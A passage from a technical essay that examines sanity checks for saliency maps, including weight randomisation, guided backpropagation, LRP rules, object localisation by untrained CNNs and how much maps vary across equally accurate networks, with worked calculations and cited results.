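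This filter is not specially suited to finding edges, since reversing all its signs also gives a map that marks the step. Only the fifth unit is then on, and the gradient is zero everywhere except for the values 1, −2 and 0.5 around the step. The map is also a crude measure of contrast. If the signal drops from 5 to some level $b$ instead of 1, the fifth response with the original signs is $1.5b - 5$. Any drop to below 3.33 therefore gives the same map, while a smaller drop does not appear in it.

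Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in stacks of convolutional layers, but there is good reason to doubt this for the plain gradient. The gradient in their small network is constant in uniform areas of the image because the network adds up all positions with equal weight. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with many random filters and a separate random weight for every filter at every position. The gradient of that network is close to pure noise. The image slightly affects the variance of the noise, but too little to see. Their gradient maps from an untrained VGG-16 also looked like noise, as did those from an untrained ResNet-50, apart from some grid-like texture. The edge-like SmoothGrad map from the randomised Inception v3, described above, suggests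 that some edge structure can survive in a deep network and that averaging over noisy copies of the image brings it out.

### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and integrated gradients, as noted above, keep the pixel values in the map however random the weights are. Suppose the derivatives $g_i$ of an untrained network behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The expected size of a pixel's score is then

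$$\mathbb E\,|x_i g_i| = |x_i|\, s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s\,|x_i|$$

The unsigned map is the photograph multiplied by random speckle. At a single pixel, the speckle's standard deviation is 76% of its mean. Averaging over a 5 × 5 block of similar pixels reduces this to 15%, and a person looking at a heatmap from a normal distance does much of this averaging by eye. Which parts stand out depends on which colour has the value zero. On MNIST that is the black background, so the digits stand out. Many ImageNet networks subtract the average colour first, so pixels whose colours are far from the average stand out instead.

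The same effect appears in trained networks. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, trained AlexNet on MNIST, gave it a handwritten 3 and computed gradient times input for several classes. The 3 was clearly visible in every map they show, whichever class they chose. The class did affect the signs. In the maps for 5 and 7, strokes that belong to those digits tended to be positive and other strokes negative. So the maps contained some evidence about the class from the network, but the outline that a viewer would notice first came from the image.

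Gupta and Arora's remedy is to make the classes compete for pixels. It relies on completeness, which gradient times input satisfies exactly in a ReLU network without bias terms. Doubling the image doubles every score in such a network, and more generally $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

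With bias terms, the pixel scores no longer sum exactly to the class score, but on VGG-19 their sum still rose roughly in line with it. One can therefore treat each pixel's score as its contribution to the class score and compare contributions between classes. The map for the chosen class keeps a positive pixel score only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative one only if no other class has a lower score there. All other pixels are set to zero.

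When Gupta and Arora randomised only the last layer of VGG-19, the competitive map went almost blank, while the ordinary map still showed a bird. The digit also disappeared from the competitive map of a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels. They argue that maps from properly trained networks survive the competition because the predicted class has a much higher score than the others, often two to four times as high, and because each class's weight is concentrated on few pixels. If every class puts its weight on a fifth of the pixels, two classes will overlap on only about 4% of them. On visual inspection, they found the surviving maps comparable in quality to the originals.

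Competition is a sensible way to remove what all the maps share, but the blank map is weaker evidence than it looks. With random weights and 1,000 classes, the chosen class has the highest or lowest score at about 2 pixels in 1,000, so the map would look blank whatever the photograph contained. Gupta and Arora's estimate is half that because it counts only the highest scores. With two classes, three quarters of the pixels would remain by the same calculation, so competition would offer little protection for a classifier that distinguishes doctors from nurses. The score at every remaining pixel also still includes the pixel's own value.

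### Backward rules that rebuild the image

Guided backpropagation never multiplies by pixel values, yet in an untrained network it can reproduce the photograph almost completely. Nie and colleagues worked out why for a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_n$ the filters and $v_n$ the weights that connect their responses at this patch to the chosen class. Ordinary backpropagation sends the following signal back to the patch:

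$$\sum_n v_n\,\mathbf 1[w_n\cdot y > 0]\;w_n$$

A filter is on when $w_n \cdot y > 0$, so every filter that is on has a positive component in the direction of the patch $y$. Ordinary backpropagation adds some of these filters and subtracts others, depending on the sign of $v_n$, so the direction they share cancels. Guided backpropagation replaces $v_n$ with $\max(v_n, 0)$, so it subtracts none of them and keeps the shared direction.

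For example, a patch of two pixels can be drawn as an arrow, here along the horizontal axis. Eight filters of equal length are spaced evenly around the circle, and the four at 67.5°, 22.5°, −22.5° and −67.5° are on. If their output weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the ordinary gradient points straight up, at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters at 67.5° and −22.5°, and their sum lies 22.5° from the patch.

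With many random filters the sideways parts average out. If all the weights have standard deviation $c$, the average contribution per filter is

$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, scaled to a fixed length. Adding up the overlapping patches gives back the image, whichever class one asks about. The last step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length $\lVert y\rVert$ to begin with. Real photographs break this assumption, so dim areas come back as strong as bright ones, and the result is more like the photograph with its contrast evened out.

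The architecture matters because each convolutional filter covers only a small patch, while a fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once. The number of filters needed grows with patch size, and about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1 with 3 × 3 colour filters. On a 64 × 64 photograph of a tabby cat, 70,000 fully connected units gave a poorer picture than 64 convolutional filters.

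Guided backpropagation reproduced fine details of the whole photograph, including the background, in the untrained VGG-16, but omitted much of the background in the trained one. Training therefore sharpened the focus by removing background. Smooth patches no longer activated the first layer's edge filters, and higher layers blocked more of the remaining patches. Nie and colleagues also loaded the trained weights only up to a given layer and left the later layers random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more background, but adding the trained dense layers, which turn features into class scores, changed almost nothing.

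So guided backpropagation does respond to some weights, and the original randomisation results understated how much it responds to the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the guided maps identical when those layers were randomised. The method is still insensitive to the later layers, which determine the class. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided map hardly changed.

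Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider family of methods, but with a different cause. Several of these methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and one version of LRP, use the $z^+$ rule, which distributes the class score as LRP does but counts only positive contributions. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the vector of scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every vector to the same direction.

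Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. If the left unit starts with the whole score, the shares after successive layers are

$$(1,\,0)\to(0.6,\,0.4)\to(0.52,\,0.48)\to(0.504,\,0.496)$$

If the right unit starts with it, the result after three layers is (0.496, 0.504), so the two opposite starting points have become almost indistinguishable. But if one of the two 40% links is negative, the two results stay at right angles no matter how many layers follow. The gradient uses signed weights, so it does not lose information in this way.

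To measure the loss, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with pairs of unrelated random vectors and compared the resulting signals in lower layers. With nearly all the modified rules, the two signals reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. DeepLIFT, a rule that lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was the clear exception. Maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM close to 1 with the converging rules, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods.

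The direction that survives still depends on the photograph and on the lower layers, so these maps can follow an object closely and even reflect learned edge filters. But they lack information about why the network chose one class over another. A signed rule in the dense layers helps only partly. On VGG-16, it let the later layers change how strongly each area showed up, but not the details within it. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation may do little harm where local, low-level features are good evidence on their own, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease.

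Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose backward pass is not a plain matrix product. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both cases. Dropping negative terms brings the backward signal at each layer closer to that layer's activations, which also brings the signal at the next layer down closer to its own activations, until the map resembles the image. On VGG-16, the cosine similarity between map and image rose as more layers used the modified rules, and it was higher with random weights than with pretrained ones. This explanation requires only that the weights have no preferred direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed that they were normally distributed. A non-normal distribution with no preferred direction worked about as well as a normal one.

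Zheng and colleagues also tried to refute the rank-1 explanation. They deleted most of the weights in the upper layers, for instance keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer. The maps lost much of their content, which did not happen with random weights. They argue that this contradicts the claim that such maps ignore the later layers. However, Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes matrices with empty or mutually orthogonal columns, and deleting nearly all the weights pushes a network towards those cases. The experiment shows that maps made with modified rules can change when the network is severely damaged, which is compatible with both explanations. The underlying problem remains undisputed, and in 2026 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method whose modified rules lead to failed sanity checks.

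### Activity that gathers on objects

An untrained network can also mark objects without any backward pass. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, used only the last feature maps, which for ResNet-50 are 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 cells. They added them up,

$$A_{ij} = \sum_k A^k_{ij}$$

and counted every cell above the average of $A$ as part of the object. A predicted box was correct if it overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 50%, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together. No class enters into this map. The test photographs came from ImageNet and from CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, and the untrained scores are averages over three random initialisations.

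| Method | Weights | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed feature maps | Pretrained | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Summed feature maps | Untrained | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| CAM | Pretrained | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| CAM | Untrained | 33.8% | 26.0% |
| Box around the whole image | None | 38.8% | 19.1% |

With summed feature maps, the pretrained network scored only 3.7 points higher than the untrained one on ImageNet and 3.0 points higher on CUB-200. A box around the whole image is often correct when the object is large, so these scores should be compared with that baseline. The untrained network's gain over the baseline was 72% of the pretrained network's gain on ImageNet and 88% on CUB-200.

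A box around the whole image is an easy baseline to beat, though, because photographers usually put their subject in the middle. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a baseline that marks only the centre scored 52.5 on ImageNet and 59.7 on CUB-200. These scores use a different measure from Cao and Wu's, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but they show how much position alone can achieve. An untrained network may well favour the centre too, because convolutional layers usually pad the image border with zeros, which tends to weaken the responses there. Cao and Wu report no control for this. A simple one would be to score each photograph's map against the box from a different photograph.

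CAM, which weights the feature maps by class, did far worse without training, and on ImageNet it scored below a box covering the whole image. Its random class weights probably explain this. If most feature maps are more active on the object, a plain sum of all 2,048 maps reinforces that shared pattern. Random weights are positive about as often as negative, so they cancel most of it, and when the negative weights outweigh the positive ones, the map highlights the background instead.

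Cao and Wu then changed the untrained network in many ways, always using summed feature maps.

| Untrained network | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| A quarter of the blocks | 42.1% | 31.8% |
| Twice the blocks | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| No skip connections | 50.8% | 42.3% |
| No batch normalisation | 49.1% | 41.0% |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| ELU instead of ReLU | 49.3% | 46.6% |
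| Sigmoid instead of ReLU | 45.5% | 22.6% |
| Arctan instead of ReLU | 36.6% | 18.1% |
| Inception v3 | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| VGG-16 | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| AlexNet | 34.6% | 24.8% |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 40.5% | 31.9% |

Deeper untrained networks localised objects better, while skip connections, which carry a block's input past its layers, made little difference. The method of drawing the random weights mattered in one case. Xavier initialisation, which does not suit ReLU networks, lowered ResNet-50's scores to 42.2% and 32.6%. Untrained Inception v3 had a slightly higher localisation score on ImageNet than pretrained ResNet-50. Six convolutional networks ranked in the same order by untrained localisation score on ImageNet as by classification accuracy after training.

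The effect is less general than the paper's title suggests. On ImageNet, untrained VGG-16 scored only 2 points higher than the whole-image box, and untrained AlexNet scored lower than the box. Cao and Wu conclude that convolutional networks have the bias and transformers do not, because pretraining improved the transformer by about 10 points on ImageNet. But the untrained transformer did almost as well as untrained VGG-16 on both datasets, so the difference between the two kinds of architecture is not that clear.

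Cao and Wu conjecture that the effect arises because backgrounds have less texture than objects, and a ReLU is more likely to turn off regions without texture as the network gets deeper. Their ablations only partly fit this explanation. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never zero, and ELU gives negative outputs where ReLU gives zero, yet both did better than ReLU, so the effect doesn't require units that switch off completely. Cao and Wu point instead to two properties the successful functions share, suppressing negative values and letting positive ones grow without limit.

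A short calculation for one layer suggests that untrained networks may instead respond to how large a patch's values are. The response of a random filter to a patch $y$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $c\lVert y\rVert$, so the average output after a ReLU is $c\lVert y\rVert/\sqrt{2\pi}$. A sum over many filters therefore depends on the patch's length $\lVert y\rVert$, and is about the same for a smooth patch as for a striped one of equal length. In very wide networks without pooling, further layers only spread this measurement over a larger area. Sensitivity to texture would have to come from something else, perhaps max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several responses and so gives a higher output when they vary.

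The same calculation helps explain the results for different activation functions. With softplus and ELU, as with ReLU, larger responses raise the average output. With arctan, positive and negative outputs cancel, and with a sigmoid the average is one half however large the responses are. Arctan scored below the whole-image box on both datasets, which fits the calculation. But the sigmoid network scored 45.5% on ImageNet, better than the calculation would suggest, so it can be only a partial explanation.

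No one seems to have independently tested the texture conjecture since. *Tobias* (2024), the journal version of Cao and Wu's paper, opens with the same finding. A direct test would put smooth objects on heavily textured backgrounds. If the conjecture is right, the untrained network's map should highlight the background.

Whatever the cause, the maps contain enough information to be useful. When training networks without labels, Cao and Wu used them to decide which half of an image to keep while replacing the rest with background from another image. They pretrained a network this way on 10,000 ImageNet images, then trained it to detect objects in a separate collection. Its detection score rose from 71.6 to 73.2, compared with 72.0 when they kept randomly chosen patches. The gain is modest, and always keeping the centre might have produced some of it.

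### How much structure an architecture provides

Other work on random networks makes these results less surprising. Xue and Roshan (2018), in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, passed images through random filters, averaged each filter's output over the whole image, and trained only a linear classifier on the averages. With 100,000 filters, this method reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As with the random ImageNet features mentioned earlier, the filters preserved information about the images, but only the trained classifier linked it to labels. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) found strong built-in biases even in simple multilayer perceptrons with random weights, so convolution is not the only source of such structure.

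Adebayo and colleagues conclude from earlier work of this kind that a map which ignores the weights may still contain information about the architecture, and could be useful for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Checking what a particular network has learned requires more than knowing its architecture.

### Which maps need trained weights

The methods can now be sorted by where their focus comes from.

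| Map | Source of focus without training | What trained weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Little, at most faint edges | Most of the focus |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The pixel values | Mainly signs and totals |
| Guided backpropagation | A near-copy of the image | Convolutional layers remove background |
| $z^+$ rules, including one version of LRP | The image | Lower layers filter it; later layers have little effect |
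| Summed feature maps | Activity that gathers on objects or near the centre | A few points of localisation |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Little, because random class weights cancel the activity | Class weights stop cancelling it |

Guided Grad-CAM combines two of these rows, and LIME's segment borders, as noted earlier, come from the photograph.

CAM and Grad-CAM maps need the most careful interpretation. Untrained CAM scored 19.1 points lower than pretrained CAM on ImageNet, but much of this gap arises because random class weights disrupt a focus that the feature maps already had, rather than from learned object recognition. In the pretrained network, the plain sum of feature maps, which uses no class weights, came within 1.0 point of CAM on ImageNet and 5.2 points on CUB-200. The plain sum did nearly as well without training. When a pretrained network's CAM map highlights the only object in a photograph,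 the map does depend on trained weights, but training may have contributed little to its location.

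## How large a difference between two maps must be to mean something

A saliency map almost always changes a little when the network's weights change, so anyone who runs the weight randomisation test has to judge how large the change is. Most researchers have used a similarity score for this, and have rated a method better the lower its score after randomisation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raise two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Noise alone can lower the score, and a faithful map should keep some of its content when only the upper layers are random.

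### Noise looks like sensitivity

In each window, the SSIM of two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average values of the two maps in the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, and $v_{AB}$ is their covariance, which is positive when the maps rise and fall together. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The left fraction compares brightness, and the right one compares contrast and pattern.

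Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. The proof is short, because the right fraction grows with $v_{AB}$. At zero covariance it equals

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance on average, so a method that outputs noise gets close to the best score available.

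Suppose both maps have values between 0 and 1, for which $C_2$ is usually 0.0009, and a variance of 0.01 in every window. If the maps are unrelated noise, the right fraction is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. If their averages are equal, the left fraction is 1, so the SSIM is also about 0.04. A method that produced such noise without using the photograph or the network would therefore pass almost perfectly. The covariance of two noise maps is rarely exactly zero in a window of 5 × 5 pixels, so the SSIM of single windows varies by about 0.2 around 0.04, but the average over a whole map stays close to 0.04.

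The formula can also make unrelated maps look similar. If the maps are just as unrelated but flatter, with a variance of 0.0001 in each window instead of 0.01, the fraction becomes 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82. Maps easily become this flat when software scales each one by its most extreme values, because one outlying pixel then squeezes all the others into a narrow range. Two unrelated maps can have an SSIM of 0.04 or 0.82 depending on their contrast, so the score means little unless the contrast is known.

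Changing the score does not remove the problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference. They scale each map so that its average squared value is 1, which avoids dependence on a single extreme pixel. Two unrelated maps that each average zero then have an expected mean squared difference of 2. In their randomisation experiments, the differences for gradient and integrated gradients maps were close to 2, the value expected from pure noise.

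This matters most for gradient-based methods, because in a deep ReLU network the gradient varies from pixel to pixel much like noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Gradient times input is also noisy for this reason, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are less so.

Noise can hide a method's failure. In a simple model, a method's map is the sum of a pattern copied from the photograph, identical for every network, and noise that is new for every network. If the pattern supplies 10% of the variance, the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.1, and the method seems to pass. Averaging each map over 50 copies with independent noise reduces the noise variance from 0.9 to 0.018. The correlation then rises to 0.1/0.118, or 0.85, although the method's use of the weights hasn't changed.

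The objection makes a pass weaker evidence but does not affect a failure. A low similarity score may come from noise, but noise cannot explain why two maps stay alike after randomisation, so the maps must still share something.

### What stays when only the top layers are random

The shared content could, however, be something the network learned. In cascading randomisation the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last steps. Binder and colleagues write such a half-random network as

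$$f(x,\theta_R) = g\big(\phi(x),\,\theta_R\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the upper layers with their random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel at all, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on that pixel. A faithful method must then give it a score of zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps agree there.

Even a modest number of such pixels keeps the similarity high. If 30% of the pixels are zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the formula given earlier for the black pixels of MNIST gives an absolute rank correlation of 0.65. A method could get a lower correlation only by giving nonzero scores to pixels that don't matter.

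Binder and colleagues illustrate the argument with LRP, the layer-by-layer division of the class score mentioned earlier. In one version, a unit with score $R$ and inputs that contribute $w_ix_i$ passes the following share to input $i$:

$$R_i = R\left((1+\beta)\,\frac{(w_ix_i)^+}{\sum_k (w_kx_k)^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{(w_ix_i)^-}{\sum_k (w_kx_k)^-}\right)$$

$+$ and $-$ denote the positive and negative contributions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the negative ones. Suppose a unit has a score of 1 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2. With $\beta=0$, which is the $z^+$ rule from the previous section, the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With $\beta=1$, they receive 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The shares add up to 1 in both cases, so the total stays constant from layer to layer.

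The illustration used a mixture of LRP rules on a pretrained VGG-16, which kept its weights up to layer 12 and was given new random weights above that, five times over. Much of the structure in the maps survived. In photographs labelled tench (a fish) and golf ball, the outline of the fish, a face and hat, the flagstick, the ball and the hole had high absolute scores both before and after randomization, while the lake, skin and grass had low ones. A map of the summed activity at layer 12, which involves no class, showed a similar pattern.

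So a map that survives the first steps of the cascade may show quite accurately what the trained lower layers respond to, and in that sense it reflects learned features. But the classifier above those layers is random, so the map is not evidence that the network can recognise a tench.

Strong responses also tend to stay influential. Consider one unit with random, normally distributed weights and two groups of inputs, where every value in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any value in the weak group. When the strong group raises the unit's output, the probability that the weak group raises it by even more is at most

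$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in each group. For $K=10$ and groups of equal size this is about 3%, and with four times as many weak inputs it is about 6%. Areas that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, whichever random weights follow. The theorem covers a single unit. For whole networks, Binder and colleagues rely on examples like the VGG-16 maps.

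Skip connections preserve still more, because they carry a block's input around any randomised layer inside it. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer at a time in a trained ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 class scores, or logits, before and after. The two sets of scores were clearly correlated. When the randomised layer was in the last stage, the LRP map hardly changed either. The part of the map that came through the skip connection stayed practically the same, while the part that came through the random weights changed a great deal but contributed less. Marking the method down for this would be unfair, because the network's output had not changed much. More generally, a poor score on a test of explanations may be the fault of the explanation or of the model, as Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

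The ResNet-34 experiment applies to fewer cases than the rest of the argument because it randomised single layers, whereas the 2018 cascade began with the output layer. Once the output layer is random, there is no reason to expect the old and new class scores to agree, even though skip connections still carry learned features up to it.

The second objection does not apply when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain that could keep a pixel unimportant. The theorem about strong inputs still holds, but the photograph's pixels are the only inputs left from the original calculation. Any remaining resemblance between the maps must come from the photograph, the architecture or the map formula. A faithful method may produce such a resemblance, since a trained and an untrained network can both respond to the same edges. Its maps would then describe both networks correctly but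 would not be evidence of learning. Complete randomisation is therefore the comparison to use when asking what a focused map shows about training. The objection does not affect the 2018 X-ray example, in which guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps after a complete reset.

### Poor under randomisation, good under occlusion

Binder and colleagues began their study because two tests disagreed. They used three pretrained networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In cascading randomisation, the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP changed less than those from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. For each map, the researchers then replaced the photograph's 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. On this occlusion test, guided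 backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the three gradient methods. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the same reversal between AttnLRP and the gradient on a vision transformer.

The reversal is good evidence that the randomisation score is a poor way to rank methods, but weaker evidence for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation marks edges, and blurring removes edges and fine texture. Regions full of sharp detail therefore lose the most when blurred, which would hurt the predictions of almost any classifier. An edge detector might have done well too, but the comparison did not include one. Guided backpropagation marked regions that mattered to the networks, but it may have located them from the photograph alone.

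Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the weights change. They want to use the similarity score only to test whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to choose between methods. This yes-or-no test still needs a threshold, but they do not propose one.

### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with changes they had first presented in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. They applied the revised test to ten saliency methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, and on a small network, LeNet, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

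One change was to randomise the layers from the input upwards. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either direction. SSIM fell faster when randomisation started at the input, for every method, including guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule. This is expected, because a random first layer corrupts the input to every layer above it, and because guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early layers, as Nie and colleagues had found. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both directions end with a completely random network, so the order can affect only the intermediate results.

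Hedström and colleagues also changed the test to reduce the effect of noise. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it with its counterpart. Using as many as 300 copies made little further difference. The similarity rose strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly at all for guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, so noise had indeed made the gradient-based methods look better. Yet the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, noise accounted for roughly a tenth of the gap, and most of the contrast between methods that Adebayo and colleagues had reported remained.

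*On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) finds that smoothing maps by averaging makes them more stable but less faithful to the original map. The smooth test therefore evaluates a somewhat different map from the one a user would see.

The most radical change, the efficient version, no longer compares the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

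$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i} p_i\log p_i$$

where $e$ is the map and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is 0 if all the pixels fall into one bin and about 4.6 if they are spread evenly over all 100. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the random network's map $\hat e$:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

For example, if the entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.6, $q$ is 0.2. The reasoning is that a random network's output has higher entropy than a trained network's, so the explanation should become more disordered too.

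This version changed the ranking a lot, placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. No method ranked first on every network and dataset.

There are good reasons not to read this as a reversal of the earlier finding. A histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are, so if the focus of a map moves from a dog to the sky, $q$ can be zero, as it would be if nothing had changed. If a Grad-CAM map goes blank, its entropy falls to zero and $q$ is −1, even though the map has changed drastically. Hedström and colleagues also included a method that outputs random numbers, and in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it. Random numbers have about the same entropy every time, so their $q$ is close to zero. A method that ranked below them must have produced maps with lower entropy after randomisation, which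 doesn't mean that its maps didn't depend on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues then graded the three versions of the test for reliability. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a tiny disturbance of the image or the weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average grade over their 16 combinations of task and methods was 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The original was never the best, but the gains are small. Because the grade measures consistency, a test that consistently measures the wrong thing could still get a high grade.

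All ten methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation. If any visible change counts as a pass, they all pass and the test can't distinguish between them. The field has not agreed on a standard set of measures to use instead. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with measures for evaluating explanations, which they sorted into 41 groups.

### How much equally accurate networks disagree

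A sensible threshold would come from comparing the maps of networks trained on the same true labels from different random starts, as suggested earlier for the label randomisation test. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) measured how much such maps differ.

Their main experiments used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, at 128 × 128 pixels. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 from different random weights, and with the training images in a different random order each time. Validation accuracy was between 87.4% and 89.1%, so by the usual standard the networks were interchangeable. For each photograph they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and took the ratio of their overall sizes:

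$$r = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

This is a signal-to-noise ratio. A value below 1 means that the differences between the networks' maps are larger than what the maps have in common. They repeated the measurement with VGG19 and ResNet101 and with other saliency methods, in some cases using only part of the validation images. The other methods included SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes on average when it is added to different combinations of the other parts.

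If each map is the shared average plus independent noise, a ratio of $r$ implies an expected cosine similarity of about $r^2/(1+r^2)$ between the maps of two such networks. Averaging 30 maps of pure noise would still give an $r$ of about 0.18, so the last column below uses $r^2 - 1/30$ in place of $r^2$. The other columns show the ratios that Woerl and colleagues report for Imagenette.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Similarity of two ResNet18 maps |
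|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad of integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.28 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

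Only Grad-CAM has signal-to-noise ratios above 1. For the plain gradient on ResNet18, the noise is about 70% larger than the signal. Woerl and colleagues picked examples by hand to show how extreme the differences can be. In a photograph of a golf ball, the areas that two networks' gradients marked barely overlapped with the average map. In their other examples, of a dog, some differences were large enough to suggest different explanations even with Grad-CAM.

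Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Its standard formula ends in a ReLU, so its maps contain no negative values, and any two of them have a positive average level in common. If every score were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average map would be 0.5 everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.29, and the ratio would be 1.73 even though the maps shared no pattern. The VGG19 result for top-layer Grad-CAM is below that. SSIM is a useful check because it treats the average level separately from the pattern. On four photographs, it ranked the methods in a similar order, except that LIME did somewhat worse. Grad-CAM's advantage is therefore probably real, but 0.85 overstates how often two networks highlight the same place.

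The variation persisted under a slower, more conventional form of training, where the ratio for ResNet18 gradients was 0.79. Replacing batch normalisation with another kind made little difference. Woerl and colleagues also trained 20 networks of each design on Fashion MNIST. Noise decreased with width and increased with depth, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling increased it sharply. The quality of a prediction did not indicate how high the ratio would be.

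Suppose that in a randomisation test the correlation between two gradient maps falls from 1 to 0 when the weights are made random. On the ResNet18 figures, switching to an equally accurate network trained from a different start would already lower the similarity to about 0.24. Roughly three quarters of the fall therefore comes from exchanging one set of weights for another, and only the remaining quarter from the loss of training. This estimate is rough because it compares a cosine with a correlation, and because Woerl and colleagues did not compute maps for untrained networks. Still, it shows that a similarity near zero, which looks like a success for a saliency method, may contain little information about learning.

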